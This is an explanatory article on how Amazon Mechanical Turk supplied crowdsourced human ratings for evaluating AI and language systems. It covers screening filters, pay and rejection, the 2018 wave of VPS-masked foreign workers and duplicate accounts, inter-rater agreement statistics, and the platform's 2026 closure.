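# Crowdsourced human rating on Amazon Mechanical Turk for AI evaluation: screening, location limits and reliability

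## How Mechanical Turk supplied human ratings of machine output

Amazon Mechanical Turk was an online marketplace where companies and researchers paid strangers small sums for small jobs. Amazon opened it in 2005 and closed it on 30 September 2026. According to Amazon's *FAQs*, the name came from an eighteenth-century chess-playing "automaton" with a human chess master hidden in the cabinet. Many of the jobs involved tasks such as tagging photographs or transcribing receipts, but researchers who built translation systems, summarisers, synthetic voices and chatbots also hired workers to judge their systems' output. A good deal of the published evidence comparing such systems rests on those judgements.

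They needed people because software is a poor judge of open-ended output. Suppose a human translator renders a sentence as "The minister resigned on Monday". One system produces "The minister quit on Monday" and another "The minister resigned on Sunday". Each shares four of its five words with the human version. If the metric also counts shared two-word sequences, the second system wins by three to two, and the second system has the day wrong. For a short story there isn't even a reference text to compare with. And some qualities, such as whether a voice sounds natural, are facts about how people respond, so at some point somebody has to ask people. (Researchers now often give the job to an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to rate outputs in place of a person. They still check such judges against human ratings.)

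### From a posted task to a payment

On Mechanical Turk, requesters were the people or organisations that posted and paid for work. Each unit of paid work was a Human Intelligence Task, or HIT. Crowd workers were recruited through the open marketplace and paid for each HIT they completed. Those who judged machine output were raters.

Suppose a team had 200 machine-written summaries and wanted five people to rate each. It would post 200 HITs, each showing one article, its summary and a question or two. Following Amazon's *HIT attributes*, the team would give each HIT a title, a description, a reward in US dollars, a time limit, an expiry date, a maximum number of workers and any requirements workers had to meet. The maximum number of workers was important because it limited how many ratings each summary could receive. For subjective questions, Amazon suggested collecting several responses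 per item so that the requester could compare them.

Workers browsed the open HITs, saw the reward and the time allowed, and could often preview the task. Amazon warned requesters that workers would skip a task whose reward looked too small for the effort. A worker who accepted a HIT received an assignment, which was a copy of the HIT reserved for that worker, and after submitting it could go on to the next summary or stop. One worker might rate 150 of the 200 summaries and another only three, so the five ratings of one summary usually came from a different set of five workers than the ratings of the next.

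The requester then approved or rejected each submission, and approval released the reward. If the requester did nothing, the system approved the work automatically after a preset delay.

Costs were low. According to Amazon's *Pricing*, the requester chose the reward and paid a 20% fee on top, with a minimum of one cent per assignment. At ten cents a rating, five ratings for each of 200 summaries cost $120. HITs with ten or more workers had an additional 20% fee, so going from nine raters per summary to ten raised the total from $216 to $280. This gave requesters a reason to stop at nine raters, even if they wanted more to average out individual error.

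### What the entry filters recorded

A requester could limit who took part by setting qualifications, which were conditions a worker had to meet to see or accept a HIT. Mechanical Turk tracked a few qualifications for every worker, and requesters could create their own.

| Filter | What it recorded | What it left unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | The share of a worker's past submissions that requesters accepted | Whether anyone had looked at the work, and what sort of work it was |
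| Number of approved HITs | How much accepted work the worker had behind them | Whether any of it resembled the rating task |
| Location | The country, or the state or region, in the worker's account address | Where the worker was sitting, and who was at the keyboard |
| Masters status | A high score in Amazon's own statistical models of worker performance | Skill at any particular kind of judgement |
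| Custom test | Answers to questions the requester had written | Effort after the test, and outside help during it |

Requesters screened workers mainly by approval rate, and Amazon's *Managing qualification types* gives a 95% minimum as its example. According to *QualificationRequirement*, Amazon set the rate at 100% for every worker with fewer than 100 submissions, because a single early rejection would otherwise distort the figure. A newcomer therefore passed any approval-rate filter, however bad their work so far, unless the requester also required more than 100 approved HITs.

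The larger weakness of the approval rate was that it counted unreviewed work as approved. If requesters checked one submission in ten and rejected every bad one they found, a worker who botched 200 of 1,000 HITs would get about 20 rejections and have an approval rate of about 98%. The rate also pooled all kinds of work, so approvals for tagging photographs counted fully towards admission to a study of literary style.

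The location filter relied on the location workers gave Amazon when they opened their accounts. Claims to live in the United States had some support because Amazon required workers there to provide taxpayer details before they could start. But that check applied only to the account, and someone in another country could use a rented server to appear to connect from the United States, as many requesters discovered in 2018.

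Workers couldn't apply for Masters status. Amazon granted it automatically, using models whose inputs included requesters' approval rates, time on the marketplace and variety of work, so it shared many of the approval rate's flaws. CloudResearch's *Selecting Worker Requirements*, guidance from a company that sold recruitment tools for Mechanical Turk, put the surcharge for Masters at 5% and found no evidence that they were worth it for basic surveys. Notes for a 2019 workshop by the Community Data Science Collective, an academic research group, recommended requiring a 95% approval rate and 1,000 approved assignments instead. Neither recommendation was specifically about rating machine output.

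Only the custom test could measure whether a person was able to do the task at hand. A requester wrote the questions and an answer key, and the system admitted those who scored high enough. This test was also the hardest to set up because the requester website did not support it, and Amazon directed requesters to its programming interface or command-line tools. Amazon's *Manage Workers* describes how a requester could also look up a worker's approval rate on that requester's past tasks, assign a private qualification to good workers and block bad ones. These options mainly helped laboratories that ran many studies.

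Requesters had to build other checks into the HIT itself. They mixed in gold questions (items whose correct rating they already knew) and attention checks (questions with an obvious or instructed answer, used to catch people who were not reading). In its *Participation Agreement*, Amazon barred workers from using scripts or other automated methods in place of their own judgement, but disclaimed any duty to screen workers or settle disputes.

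### Pay and rejection

When each task pays a flat price, raters who read carefully earn less per hour than those who rush. At ten cents a rating, someone who spends a minute on each summary earns $6 an hour, and someone who spends twenty seconds earns $18.

Most workers earned little. Kotaro Hara and colleagues, in *Data Driven Analysis of Workers Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2018), used a browser extension that logged 3.8 million HITs by 2,676 workers between September 2014 and January 2017. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4% earned more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. These figures account for unpaid time, such as hours spent looking for tasks or on work that was never paid for. The sample included only people who chose to install the extension, so the exact figures may not apply to all workers. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey, more than half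 of workers also reported earning less than the minimum wage.

The requester's power to reject work countered the incentive to rush. A rejected worker lost the payment, and the rejection lowered the approval rate on which future work depended. Amazon's *Approving and rejecting work* advised requesters to reject only where a worker had plainly made no effort, and noted that most workers "zealously guard their approval rating". The contract required good cause for a rejection, and Amazon's *RejectAssignment* required a written message with it. But the requester alone decided, and a worker who objected could write to the requester but might not get an answer.

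Workers say this system gave them very little protection. Krista Pawloski, who started on Mechanical Turk in 2008 and later became an organiser, wrote in In These Times' *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race* that requesters, often hidden behind pseudonyms, could deny that a job had been done and refuse payment without consequence. Workers could spend hours contesting a refusal. Krystal Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, recalled mass rejections of finished work, suspensions by faulty algorithms, and bans on people for sharing an internet address with a relative. 404 Media's *Amazon Turkers Who Train AI Say They’re Locked Out of Their Work*, which drew on a workers' group, reported that some workers also lost access to money they had earned when Amazon locked their accounts. Pawloski and Kauffman both campaigned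 with that group, Turkopticon, which would have heard mostly from people with grievances. But the contract terms do support their central complaint that no third party would hear an appeal.

Mass rejection also made approval-rate filters less reliable, because a worker's rate could reflect bad luck with requesters as well as carelessness. If one requester rejected a batch of 60 HITs, fairly or not, a worker with 900 approvals and no earlier rejections would fall to just under 94%, below the usual cut-off.

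Workers could rate requesters on Turkopticon, which Lily Irani and Six Silberman began as a student project in 2008. It grew to more than half a million reviews, by Pawloski's count in *In These Times*. Requesters who rejected work freely could expect experienced workers to avoid them, so they had a reason to approve almost everything, including work that deserved rejection.

The threat of rejection was weakest in tasks where no answer was plainly wrong, which included most questions about the quality of text. A requester can see when a worker has mislabeled a photograph of a cat. But a worker who rates every summary 4 out of 5 may have clicked without reading, or may have found them all fairly good.

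### Scales, comparisons and agreement

Raters judged output in two main formats. In a scale rating, the rater gives a single output a number, such as 1 for incoherent or 5 for fully coherent. In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two outputs for the same input and picks the better one. Scale ratings give some indication of absolute quality and let researchers add a new system later, but raters use the numbers differently and their standards drift as they work. Pairwise comparisons avoid this problem because raters only have to decide which output is better. However, a system can win every comparison and still be terrible if its rivals are worse. The number of pairs also grows quickly, with ten systems making 45.

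Ratings in either format can be assessed for reliability and validity. Reliability is how far ratings agree across raters or across repetitions of the same study, and validity is how far they measure the quality the researchers set out to measure. Reliability is much easier to check because it requires only the ratings themselves. Checking validity also requires something to compare them with, such as a known right answer or the judgment of someone with relevant training.

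The obvious way to check reliability is to count how often raters agree, and it can mislead badly. Suppose two raters each mark the same 100 chatbot answers as acceptable or unacceptable:

| | Rater B: acceptable | Rater B: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: acceptable** | 88 | 5 |
| **Rater A: unacceptable** | 5 | 2 |

The two raters agree on 90 answers out of 100, but each marks 93% of answers acceptable. Two people who marked 93% of answers acceptable at random would agree about 87% of the time, because both would say "acceptable" in 0.93 × 0.93 = 86.5% of cases and "unacceptable" in 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.5%.

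Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. It takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most there could have been:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If the raters had split their verdicts evenly, both accepting 45 answers, both rejecting 45 and disagreeing on 10, they would still have agreed on 90 out of 100, but kappa would have been 0.80.

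Nearly all the answers were good, so the raters had few chances to show that they could spot a bad one, and the 0.23 is not enough to conclude that they were careless. But of the 12 answers that at least one rater marked unacceptable, the raters agreed on only two. If the study was meant to find bad answers, these ratings are of little use for that, despite the 90%.

Kappa in this form compares two raters who have judged the same items. A Mechanical Turk study seldom had that shape, because dozens of people each rated some of the items. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, copes with any number of raters and with missing ratings. It works from disagreement:

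α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Observed disagreement is how much ratings of the same item differ, while expected disagreement is how much two ratings drawn at random from the whole study would differ. For the table above, alpha is 0.24, almost the same as kappa. Alpha can also account for how far apart two ratings are. On a numerical scale, the difference is usually squared, so a 4 against a 5 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16. Krippendorff advised relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.80. His advice was meant for researchers who sort texts into categories under written rules. Ratings of whether a story is enjoyable often fall well below these levels, partly because raters' tastes differ.

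Raters can agree closely and still be wrong, which agreement statistics cannot detect. Suppose raters with no medical training judge 100 answers to medical questions. Half the answers are fluent and half are clumsy, and 25 in each half are correct. Without quite realising it, the raters mark the fluent answers as correct and the clumsy ones as wrong. They agree on every item, so kappa and alpha are both exactly 1, but only half their verdicts are right, which is no better than chance. A hundred more raters of the same kind would not change this, because adding raters reduces the effect of independent errors but not of errors that all the raters share. If five raters are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right about 84% of the time.

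### The early case for crowds

The best-known early argument for using Mechanical Turk in language research depended on workers' errors being independent. In *Cheap and Fast, But Is It Good?* (2008), Rion Snow, Brendan O'Connor, Daniel Jurafsky and colleagues had ten Mechanical Turk workers label each item in five tasks that experts had already labelled. The tasks included scoring the emotion in news headlines, judging how similar two words are, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They paid about $26 for nearly 22,000 labels.

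Individual workers' ratings were noisier than individual experts', but averaging the workers' ratings gave good results. In the emotion task, it took four workers on average to match one expert. When workers judged whether one sentence follows from another, their majority vote agreed with the expert labels about 90% of the time, close to the rate at which experts agreed with each other. Giving more weight to workers who did well on items with known answers improved the results further.

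The 2008 experiment was good evidence that ordinary readers, taken several at a time, can supply labels for short items on which experts mostly agree. It was weaker support for later uses, such as comparing two machine-written stories, where raters have more to read and there is no answer key. The 2008 workers labelled short items written by people, and their labels could be checked against expert ones. The experiment also could not show that the pool of workers would stay the same.

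Researchers went on to use Mechanical Turk for harder tasks, such as rating generated stories and poems. In 2021, Marzena Karpinska and colleagues wrote in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* that most researchers in such fields justified their modelling choices with crowd ratings from the platform. They surveyed 45 papers on open-ended generation and found that the great majority left out crucial details of how the rating was done.

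### The closure in 2026

Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers on 30 July 2026, and news of the full closure broke on 25 August. A banner on the site gave 30 September as the last day. Kauffman says that only a fraction of workers saw the banner, and that most of the workers she met heard about the closure from one another before Amazon's email arrived two days later. According to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026), requesters had until 30 October to approve or reject the last submissions, and any they left were approved automatically. Their transaction records stay available until 28 January 2027.

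Amazon's only explanation for closing Mechanical Turk was that it regularly evaluates its services and had made the decision "following an assessment". Pawloski, quoted in The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026), described years of decline in which Amazon put fewer resources into the service while rivals appeared and workers left for them. TechSpot's *Amazon shutting down Mechanical Turk* (2026) also cited newer competitors and AI-based platforms. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) gave more weight to AI itself, saying it had made the distinction between what computers could do and what needed a person less clear.

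Competition seems to explain more of Mechanical Turk's decline than AI replacing human judgement does, at least for rating work. The Next Web reported that the market for human-labelled data had grown, whereas rivals should have shrunk too if AI had simply removed the need for human judgement. Firms such as Prolific, Mercor and Scale AI were recruiting people to help train models. The newer firms sold selected workforces and expert annotation, while Mechanical Turk had sold open access at a few cents a task.

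## The 2018 crisis: workers abroad in studies restricted to the United States

Mechanical Turk had workers in many countries, but requesters often admitted only those with US accounts. Many did this because they needed workers who knew English well. Someone choosing between two English summaries has to notice a misplaced "not" or an odd idiom, and requiring a US address was the easiest substitute for a language test. Other tasks depended on cultural knowledge. In *Crowdsourcing Participatory Evaluation of Medical Pictograms Using Amazon Mechanical Turk*, workers guessed what instructions medical drawings were meant to convey. The researchers limited the task to the United States because earlier work had shown that cultural background affects how people read such drawings. Political scientists studying American public opinion also needed American respondents.

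Studies open to workers in any country could also have problems. For *Perception of an ambiguous figure is affected by own-age social biases*, researchers recruited 666 people with no limit on location and showed them a drawing that looks like either a young or an old woman. Of the 225 participants in India, 55% failed the attention checks, compared with 6% of the 418 in the United States. The researchers suspected that many people in India had misunderstood the instructions, or that the illusion did not work across cultures, and they analysed only the American data.

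Restricting HITs to US workers gave people elsewhere a good reason to want a US account, because those HITs tended to pay better and a dollar buys more in a country with low prices.

### Tracing the bad data

In the summer of 2018, researchers began sharing reports of strange results. Moss, in *A Front Row Seat to the Data Quality Crisis in Online Research*, recalls gibberish in text boxes, the absence of correlations that should have been obvious, and many participants who seemed to be in the same unlikely place, such as a lake in Kansas. Hui Bai, a graduate student at the University of Minnesota, had linked bad answers to repeated map coordinates. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Researchers Investigate Problems With MTurk Data*, Bai then asked other researchers what they had seen to find out how large the problem was.

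*Data contamination on MTurk* (Ryan, 2018) was one of the most detailed early reports. Ryan and Yanna Krupnikov had run an experiment on political advertising that July. Of the 1,097 responses, 68 had the same coordinates in Buffalo, New York. Forty-seven of those 68 gave their age as 30, and 46 of the 47 said they were male (the other skipped the question). When asked for comments, most wrote "good". The study also included a timed sorting task, and hitting keys at random could make its results unusable. The results were unusable for 96% of the Buffalo group, compared with 10% of people whose coordinates appeared only once.

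One answer mentioned that the candidate had resigned from a job, which only participants in a different condition of the experiment had learned. Ryan concluded that a single person or group was answering through several accounts, probably with some help from software, and estimated that at least 9.38% of responses were fraudulent. Coordinates alone were not enough to identify these responses, because twenty responses from other places had the same one-word comments and many honest participants shared coordinates with someone else by coincidence.

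The explanation that workers abroad were hiding their location held up better than the one in some news coverage, which blamed bots (programs that fill in surveys without a person). Every connection to a website comes from an IP address, a number that lookup services can match to a rough location. Someone who connects through a virtual private server (VPS), a rented remote computer, shows the website the server's address instead of their own. The term VPS here also covers VPNs and proxies, which have the same effect. Hundreds of people who rent servers in the same building will therefore all appear to be there.

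Dennis, Goodson and Pearson (2018), in *Online Worker Fraud and Evolving Threats to the Integrity of MTurk Data*, found VPS users in the samples of two independent studies. These workers had passed a set of standard filters but gave very poor answers. The researchers also pointed out that IP addresses were not designed to identify individuals, so screening by address would always have gaps.

To test this idea, CloudResearch, then called TurkPrime, traced about 60 of the suspicious locations to data centres and invited workers who had submitted more than 80% of their HITs from them. Moss and Litman, in *After the Bot Scare*, compared just over 140 of these workers with 100 others. One question showed a picture of an eggplant, which Indian English calls a "brinjal". Among the data-centre users, 89% wrote "brinjal", while 95% of the comparison group wrote "eggplant". In a four-question test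 of basic English vocabulary, 96% of the comparison group got everything right, and most of the data-centre users did not.

The data-centre users were not simply clicking at random, though. More than half gave answers to a personality questionnaire that were about as inconsistent as random clicking would produce, but they handled short questions in plain English well and guessed the height of Mount Everest more accurately than the comparison group. They also took nearly twice as long over the whole study, which fits people struggling with a second language or doing several HITs at once better than a program built for speed.

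CloudResearch sells tools for blocking such workers, and the test compared two extremes. One group consisted of habitual VPS users, and the company had already used its own blocking tools to clean the other. The result therefore says little about how common the problem was. (A later account of the company's eggplant test put the "brinjal" share among VPS users at only a little over half. Even that would be strange in a sample of Americans.)

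### An audit of five years of studies

The best evidence on the scale of the problem comes from a 2020 paper by political scientists who did not sell a screening service. They began with their own records of 37 studies since 2013, which had 24,610 respondents and were all limited to US workers with approval rates of at least 95%. They ran each respondent's IP address through a commercial lookup service that flags foreign addresses and likely use of a virtual private server (VPS).

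About 20% of respondents had a flagged IP address in the summer and autumn of 2018, but the share had already passed 15% in April 2015, and a few foreign addresses dated back to 2013. Among respondents whose foreign location was visible, about 18% were in Venezuela, the largest group, and about 12% were in India. These respondents may have forgotten to switch on a virtual private server (VPS), and those who hid their location could have had a different mix of nationalities. The older figures are also rough because IP addresses are reassigned, so a 2018 lookup could misclassify a connection made in 2015.

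Workers with flagged IP addresses may still give good data, since many Americans use a VPS for privacy and some travel abroad. To test whether flagged workers gave worse data, the team ran two new surveys. In August 2018, 576 people completed the first, and in September 1,440 completed the second. Both required US accounts and approval rates above 95%, and the August survey also required at least 100 completed HITs.

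The team did not rely on familiar attention checks, which experienced workers recognise. They asked for a birth year at the start and an age at the end, and compared the two. They also asked for a city, and later had respondents pick it out of a list that included ten of the country's least populated cities. Respondents had to describe the survey's main task in a few words and could leave comments. The team counted answers such as "Texas, Texas" for a place or "NICE" for the task as failures. The September survey added two ordinary attention checks.

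| Connection | Share of August sample | August: failed at least one quality check | Share of September sample | September: passed both attention checks | September: failed at least one quality check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US address, no sign of a VPS | 81.7% | 2.8% | 73.1% | 58.7% | 8.6% |
| VPS | 12.3% | 23.9% | 19.3% | 31.1% | 48.2% |
| Foreign address, no VPS | 4.3% | 32.0% | 6.9% | 41.0% | 31.9% |
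| Uncertain | 1.6% | 11% | 0.6% | 22.2% | 25.0% |

The uncertain group had only nine people in each survey, so its percentages mean very little. The final column also leaves out everyone who failed both attention checks, because the September survey ended early for them.

VPS users did about as badly as people with openly foreign addresses, or worse. If most of them had been Americans guarding their privacy, their results should have been closer to those in the first row. Their party preference also matched their political ideology less closely than one would expect of Americans. The correlation between the two was 0.86 among unflagged respondents in August and 0.45 among VPS users.

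The September figures also show that the usual attention checks helped little with this problem. Flagged workers made up 27% of the sample and still made up 17% of those who passed both checks. Four in ten unflagged workers failed at least one check, so a requester who removed every foreign and VPS connection would still have had many careless workers.

The August survey also contained an experiment. Respondents judged six people from short descriptions, which the team varied to measure how much each of nine changes affected the judgements. The team then compared these effects between groups using a slope, where 1 would mean that both groups reacted equally strongly. The slope for flagged respondents against unflagged ones was 0.284, so the changes affected flagged respondents less than a third as much. With everyone included, the slope was 0.871, so the effects were about 13% smaller than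 among unflagged respondents alone.

That is close to what averaging the two groups would give. If 83.3% of a sample reacts fully and 16.7% reacts 0.284 times as strongly, the average reaction is 0.88 times the full one. The team drew the same conclusions from the experiment either way, but warned against assuming this for other studies, especially those of rare attitudes or behaviour.

A second group of political scientists surveyed 2,000 workers on 17 August 2018 and reached similar totals. About 6% of responses came from foreign addresses, 16% came from blacklisted addresses, and about 5% shared an address with another response. Allowing for overlaps, about 20% were suspicious in at least one of these ways. However, when the audit team checked its own data against the same blacklist source, the source flagged some ordinary home connections and missed some VPS providers. The second group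 also found suspicious addresses behind roughly 18% of responses in two Mechanical Turk samples from 2015, against 4% in a sample from a managed survey panel that year. Both groups therefore found signs that the problem was already several years old when researchers noticed it in 2018.

### Blocking by IP address

The audit team also tried to stop flagged workers before they could start a survey. Their survey looked up each visitor's IP address, warned people to turn off any VPS, and blocked anyone who still appeared to be using one or to be abroad. On 11 October 2018, 406 people tried to take a survey with this check. It blocked 85, 67 for VPS use and 18 for foreign addresses. The lookup failed for six others, whom the system let through, and all six had ordinary home connections in small Midwestern towns.

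Nobody used the appeal process, although one person complained, saying they were an American abroad. The team took the lack of appeals as a sign that few of the 85 were honest US residents. This is fairly weak evidence, since someone wrongly turned away from a small payment might well move on to the next HIT. The team also could not count people whose VPS the lookup service failed to recognise.

*Upon Repeated Reflection*, a study from August 2018, required workers to have a 98% approval rate and more than 100 completed HITs, but still received many attempts from Venezuela. The survey blocked these automatically. Some of the same accounts then returned with apparent US locations, and the study did not exclude them for this. When workers can see why they were blocked, they can work out what to change.

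Checking IP addresses after data collection could catch some of the workers abroad who got in. In *Changes in substance use, recovery, and quality of life*, a study from early in the pandemic, only 5% of the collected data passed every attention and comprehension check. The researchers then looked up the IP addresses of the people who had passed and found that 19% were probably outside the United States, which left 79 participants. Both cases suggest that screening by IP address was worth doing, but that requesters could not assume it had removed everyone abroad. Some requesters could not easily screen this way because European data protection law limits the collection of IP addresses.

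Amazon could see much more about workers than any requester could. By 2020, according to Amazon's *Important updates on MTurk marketplace integrity, Worker identity and Requester tools*, the company was individually reviewing identity documents from US workers, verifying phone numbers, and analysing network locations and device details to check that workers were where they claimed to be. It was also working to shut down websites used to transfer worker accounts.

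These measures may have helped. The second group of political scientists repeated its survey in July 2020 with the same 95% approval filter. The share of foreign addresses had fallen by roughly 90%, and the share of suspicious addresses of all kinds had dropped from about 20% to 10%. But the share of people who claimed at least two unlikely things about themselves, such as gang membership or an artificial limb, had risen from 6% to 21%. The researchers called these people trolls and thought many were joking.

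The address figures may have improved partly because workers abroad got better at hiding their locations. When the survey asked for the date, 17% of respondents put the day before the month, which is unusual in the United States. Some may have been immigrants, but others may have been workers abroad, who may also have said yes to questions they only half understood, as people often do.

### People rather than bots

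The tendency to say yes is one of the main findings of Jaffe, Moss, Hartman and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots Ruining Social Science Are Not Bots at All*. Across four studies spanning five years, on Mechanical Turk and other recruitment platforms, they traced most bad data to people outside the United States. Workers with a record of poor data took a version of the eggplant test, and 96% used the Indian-English names, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. They also made some typically human errors. For example, they guessed a lower height for Mount Everest after seeing a low number. (CAPTCHAs, automatic tests meant to be easy for people and hard for software, had pointed the same way in 2018, when nearly everyone passed them.)

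The researchers then invited people with suspicious records to video calls. In *Data Quality*, Moss, Litman and Robinson describe participants in rooms full of computers where other people were also taking surveys. Even while sharing their screens, participants said they had recently bought homes in McMullen, Alabama, which has 32 residents. They also claimed to have travelled with cruise lines that do not exist. Many market research surveys pay only people who fit a certain profile, so workers learn that answering "yes" keeps them in the survey.

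This habit also affects ratings of machine output, because a worker who approves of everything will give a poor system good marks. Ryan had already seen a version of it in 2018, when the 47 most suspicious respondents never gave the candidate either of the two lowest ratings.

Jaffe and colleagues make a strong case that these particular workers were human. But they selected people with bad records, so their results tell us less about careless workers in the United States, who may be harder to pick out. Justin Sulik, who co-wrote a rebuttal of an earlier claim that bots supplied almost all of one Mechanical Turk sample, told the Association for Psychological Science that careless people were the bigger worry. The September 2018 survey somewhat supports this view, since many unflagged workers failed attention checks. The studies by Jaffe and colleagues ended in 2023, so they can't show how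 many survey answers now come from AI agents.

Several of the researchers also work for CloudResearch. After Amazon announced the closure, CloudResearch's *Connect* page promoted the company's panel as a replacement for Mechanical Turk. CloudResearch's estimates of how much data is bad deserve more caution than its evidence about who produced it, because the audit team had independently found little sign of bots. Moss reports that 65,000 (39%) of about 165,000 workers the company vetted gave junk data. For market research in general, NORC's *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026) cites an estimate of 15–30%. The figures cover different groups, so they don't conflict, but neither can be applied to a particular set of ratings.

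### What random answers do to a comparison

All of this evidence comes from surveys and psychology experiments, and none of these researchers asked flagged workers to rate machine output. But rating machine output, like answering the survey questions, depends largely on careful reading in English, and the effect of random answers is easy to work out.

Suppose raters compare answers from two chatbots, A and B, and 70% of attentive raters prefer A. Now suppose 20% of the raters pick at random, so half of them choose A:

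observed preference for A = 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.66

System A still wins, but its lead over an even split has shrunk from 20 points to 16. The number of ratings needed to detect a lead is roughly proportional to the inverse square of that lead, so it rises by a factor of (20/16)², or about 1.6. For an 80% chance of detecting A's lead at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need about 47 independent ratings if everyone were attentive and about 75 with the random raters included.

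Extra ratings are affordable when one system is much better, but often the difference is small. If 55% of attentive raters prefer A and 20% of all raters answer at random, the observed preference for A is 54%, and the study needs about 1,220 ratings instead of 780. A team that planned for 780 would be more likely to report that two systems were equally good when one was better. The number of ratings needed rises faster as random raters become more common. When they make up 40% of the sample, a study needs about 2.8 times as many ratings as it would without them.

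Inattentive raters distort scale ratings differently. Suppose attentive raters give one system an average of 4.5 out of 5 and another 1.5. If a fifth of raters choose numbers at random, averaging 3, the scores become 4.2 and 1.8. The better system still ranks first, but the gap shrinks from 3 points to 2.4. If that fifth always gives a 5 instead, the scores become 4.6 and 2.2. The gap is still 2.4 points, but the weaker system's score is now 0.7 points too high.

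Inattentive raters may also share a habit. Suppose answers A and B are equally good, A always appears on the left, and a fifth of raters always click on the left. Then A gets 60% of the votes, however large the study. Putting the answers in random order solves this, but it would not help if inattentive raters always picked the longer answer.

### One person with many accounts

A virtual private server (VPS) hides a worker's location. Buying or borrowing an account also gets around the other checks, because the account keeps its approval rate and US registration. Moss and colleagues found social media posts offering such accounts for sale or rent. One family told interviewers that several of them shared an account, and apparently saw nothing wrong with it. Moss also describes excluding one participant from the next day's interviews, then seeing the same men on screen under a different account.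 Amazon's rules forbade all this, and the company reminded workers in *Happenings at MTurk* that each had to use their own "independent human judgment".

Researchers had seen small signs of duplicate accounts before. In the medical pictogram study, three pairs among the 104 responses each shared an IP address, and in two of those pairs the answers were nearly identical. Wang, Jui and Thorpe (2025), in *Is Crowdsourcing a Puppet Show?*, found duplicate accounts on a much larger scale, more or less by accident. They had run two studies of passwords and PINs in 2022, both open only to US workers with approval rates of at least 95% and at least 500 completed tasks.

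In the first study, 558 accounts each created a password, and many chose matching passwords, including some very unusual ones. The researchers checked how common each password was in a collection of 5.6 billion leaked passwords and calculated that the matches would almost never arise by chance. They identified 31 people or groups who together ran 193 accounts, about 35% of the total, including one that ran 57.

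The second study gave each of 698 accounts a random four-digit PIN and stored it in the browser. Accounts in the same experimental group that used the same browser got the same PIN, so matching PINs pointed to a shared browser. About 55% of accounts had the same PIN as another account. The test was less certain than Wang and colleagues suggest, because they calculated the chance that two accounts would share one particular PIN, when a match on any PIN would have counted. With four groups of 167 to 181 accounts, chance alone should produce about six matching pairs, which would explain about 12 of the suspect accounts and leave more than 350. Some of those could have belonged to different people sharing a computer.

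People seemed to be running the linked accounts by hand. Their scrolling, searching and mistakes varied, and only one of the 31 operators in the password study gave identical answers to every multiple-choice question. Attention checks are unlikely to catch such accounts, since a person who can pass a check on one account can pass it on the others. Wang and colleagues did not establish where the operators were, and a test of location would not catch a US resident with several accounts.

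The password study tested whether a new system led people to choose stronger passwords. It found a significant effect with the linked accounts removed (p = 0.002) but not with them included (p = 0.466). This is an example of dilution, but the way the researchers removed accounts may also have affected the result. They used passwords to decide which accounts to remove, then measured the strength of the remaining passwords. They also removed more accounts from some groups than others, 76 of 181 in one and 53 of 185 in another.

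For ratings of machine output, linked accounts are worse than random noise because votes from one person are not independent, so their errors do not cancel out. The votes also agree with one another, which makes the ratings look more reliable than they are.

Suppose five accounts label each chatbot answer as acceptable or unacceptable, and both labels are equally common. If one person runs three of the accounts and gives each answer the same label from all three, three of the ten pairs of accounts always agree. The table shows how this affects Krippendorff's alpha, the chance-corrected measure of agreement, and the majority vote. In the table, a careful rater is right 70% of the time.

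| Who gives the five ratings | Pairs that agree | Alpha | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people answering at random | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Three people answering at random, one with three accounts | 65% | 0.30 | 50% |
| Five careful raters | 58% | 0.16 | 84% |
| Three careful raters, one with three accounts | 71% | 0.41 | 70% |

In the second row, none of the raters read anything, yet alpha is higher than for five careful raters. In the last row, accuracy falls even though agreement rises, because the person with three accounts now decides every vote. A requester who used alpha to choose between the last two sets of ratings would pick the less accurate one.

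The operators in the password study mostly varied their answers instead of copying them exactly. An operator who varies them at random adds ordinary noise and does not raise agreement, but one who actually reads the material being rated will tend to have the same opinion each time. The count of raters is also misleading. If one person had cast 57 of 558 votes between two systems, that person's taste would have made up a tenth of the result, and a standard significance test would have treated those votes as 57 separate opinions.

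### Who a location restriction leaves out

A location restriction also removes people who would have done the job well. In the ambiguous figure study, 45% of the participants in India, about 100 people, passed the attention checks. The researchers dropped them along with the rest because they weren't sure the illusion worked across cultures. A requester who only wants careful readers has less reason to exclude such workers.

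The findings about VPS users are also weak evidence about honest workers in the same countries. People who disguise their location to reach better-paid HITs are a selected group, and some of them ran several accounts or worked in organised teams. The location filter would have excluded someone in Chennai with excellent English and a truthful address from these samples.

Even before any restriction, most Mechanical Turk workers were white Americans, and the next largest group was workers in India, according to *Conducting Online Behavioral Research Using Crowdsourcing Services in Japan*. Workers without a US taxpayer number could only turn their earnings into Amazon gift cards, which discouraged people elsewhere. Researchers in Japan who wanted Japanese participants had to use other services.

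For ratings of AI systems, this affects whose preferences count. Suppose 60% of American raters prefer a chatbot with a breezy manner and 60% of Indian raters prefer a more formal one. A study restricted to the United States will find that the breezy chatbot is better, while one with equal numbers from both countries will find a tie. Both results are correct, but only the second is very informative about a product that people use in both countries. The restriction makes sense when raters judge whether a text would sound natural to Americans. When they check whether a summary leaves out an important fact, their country matters much less than how well they read.

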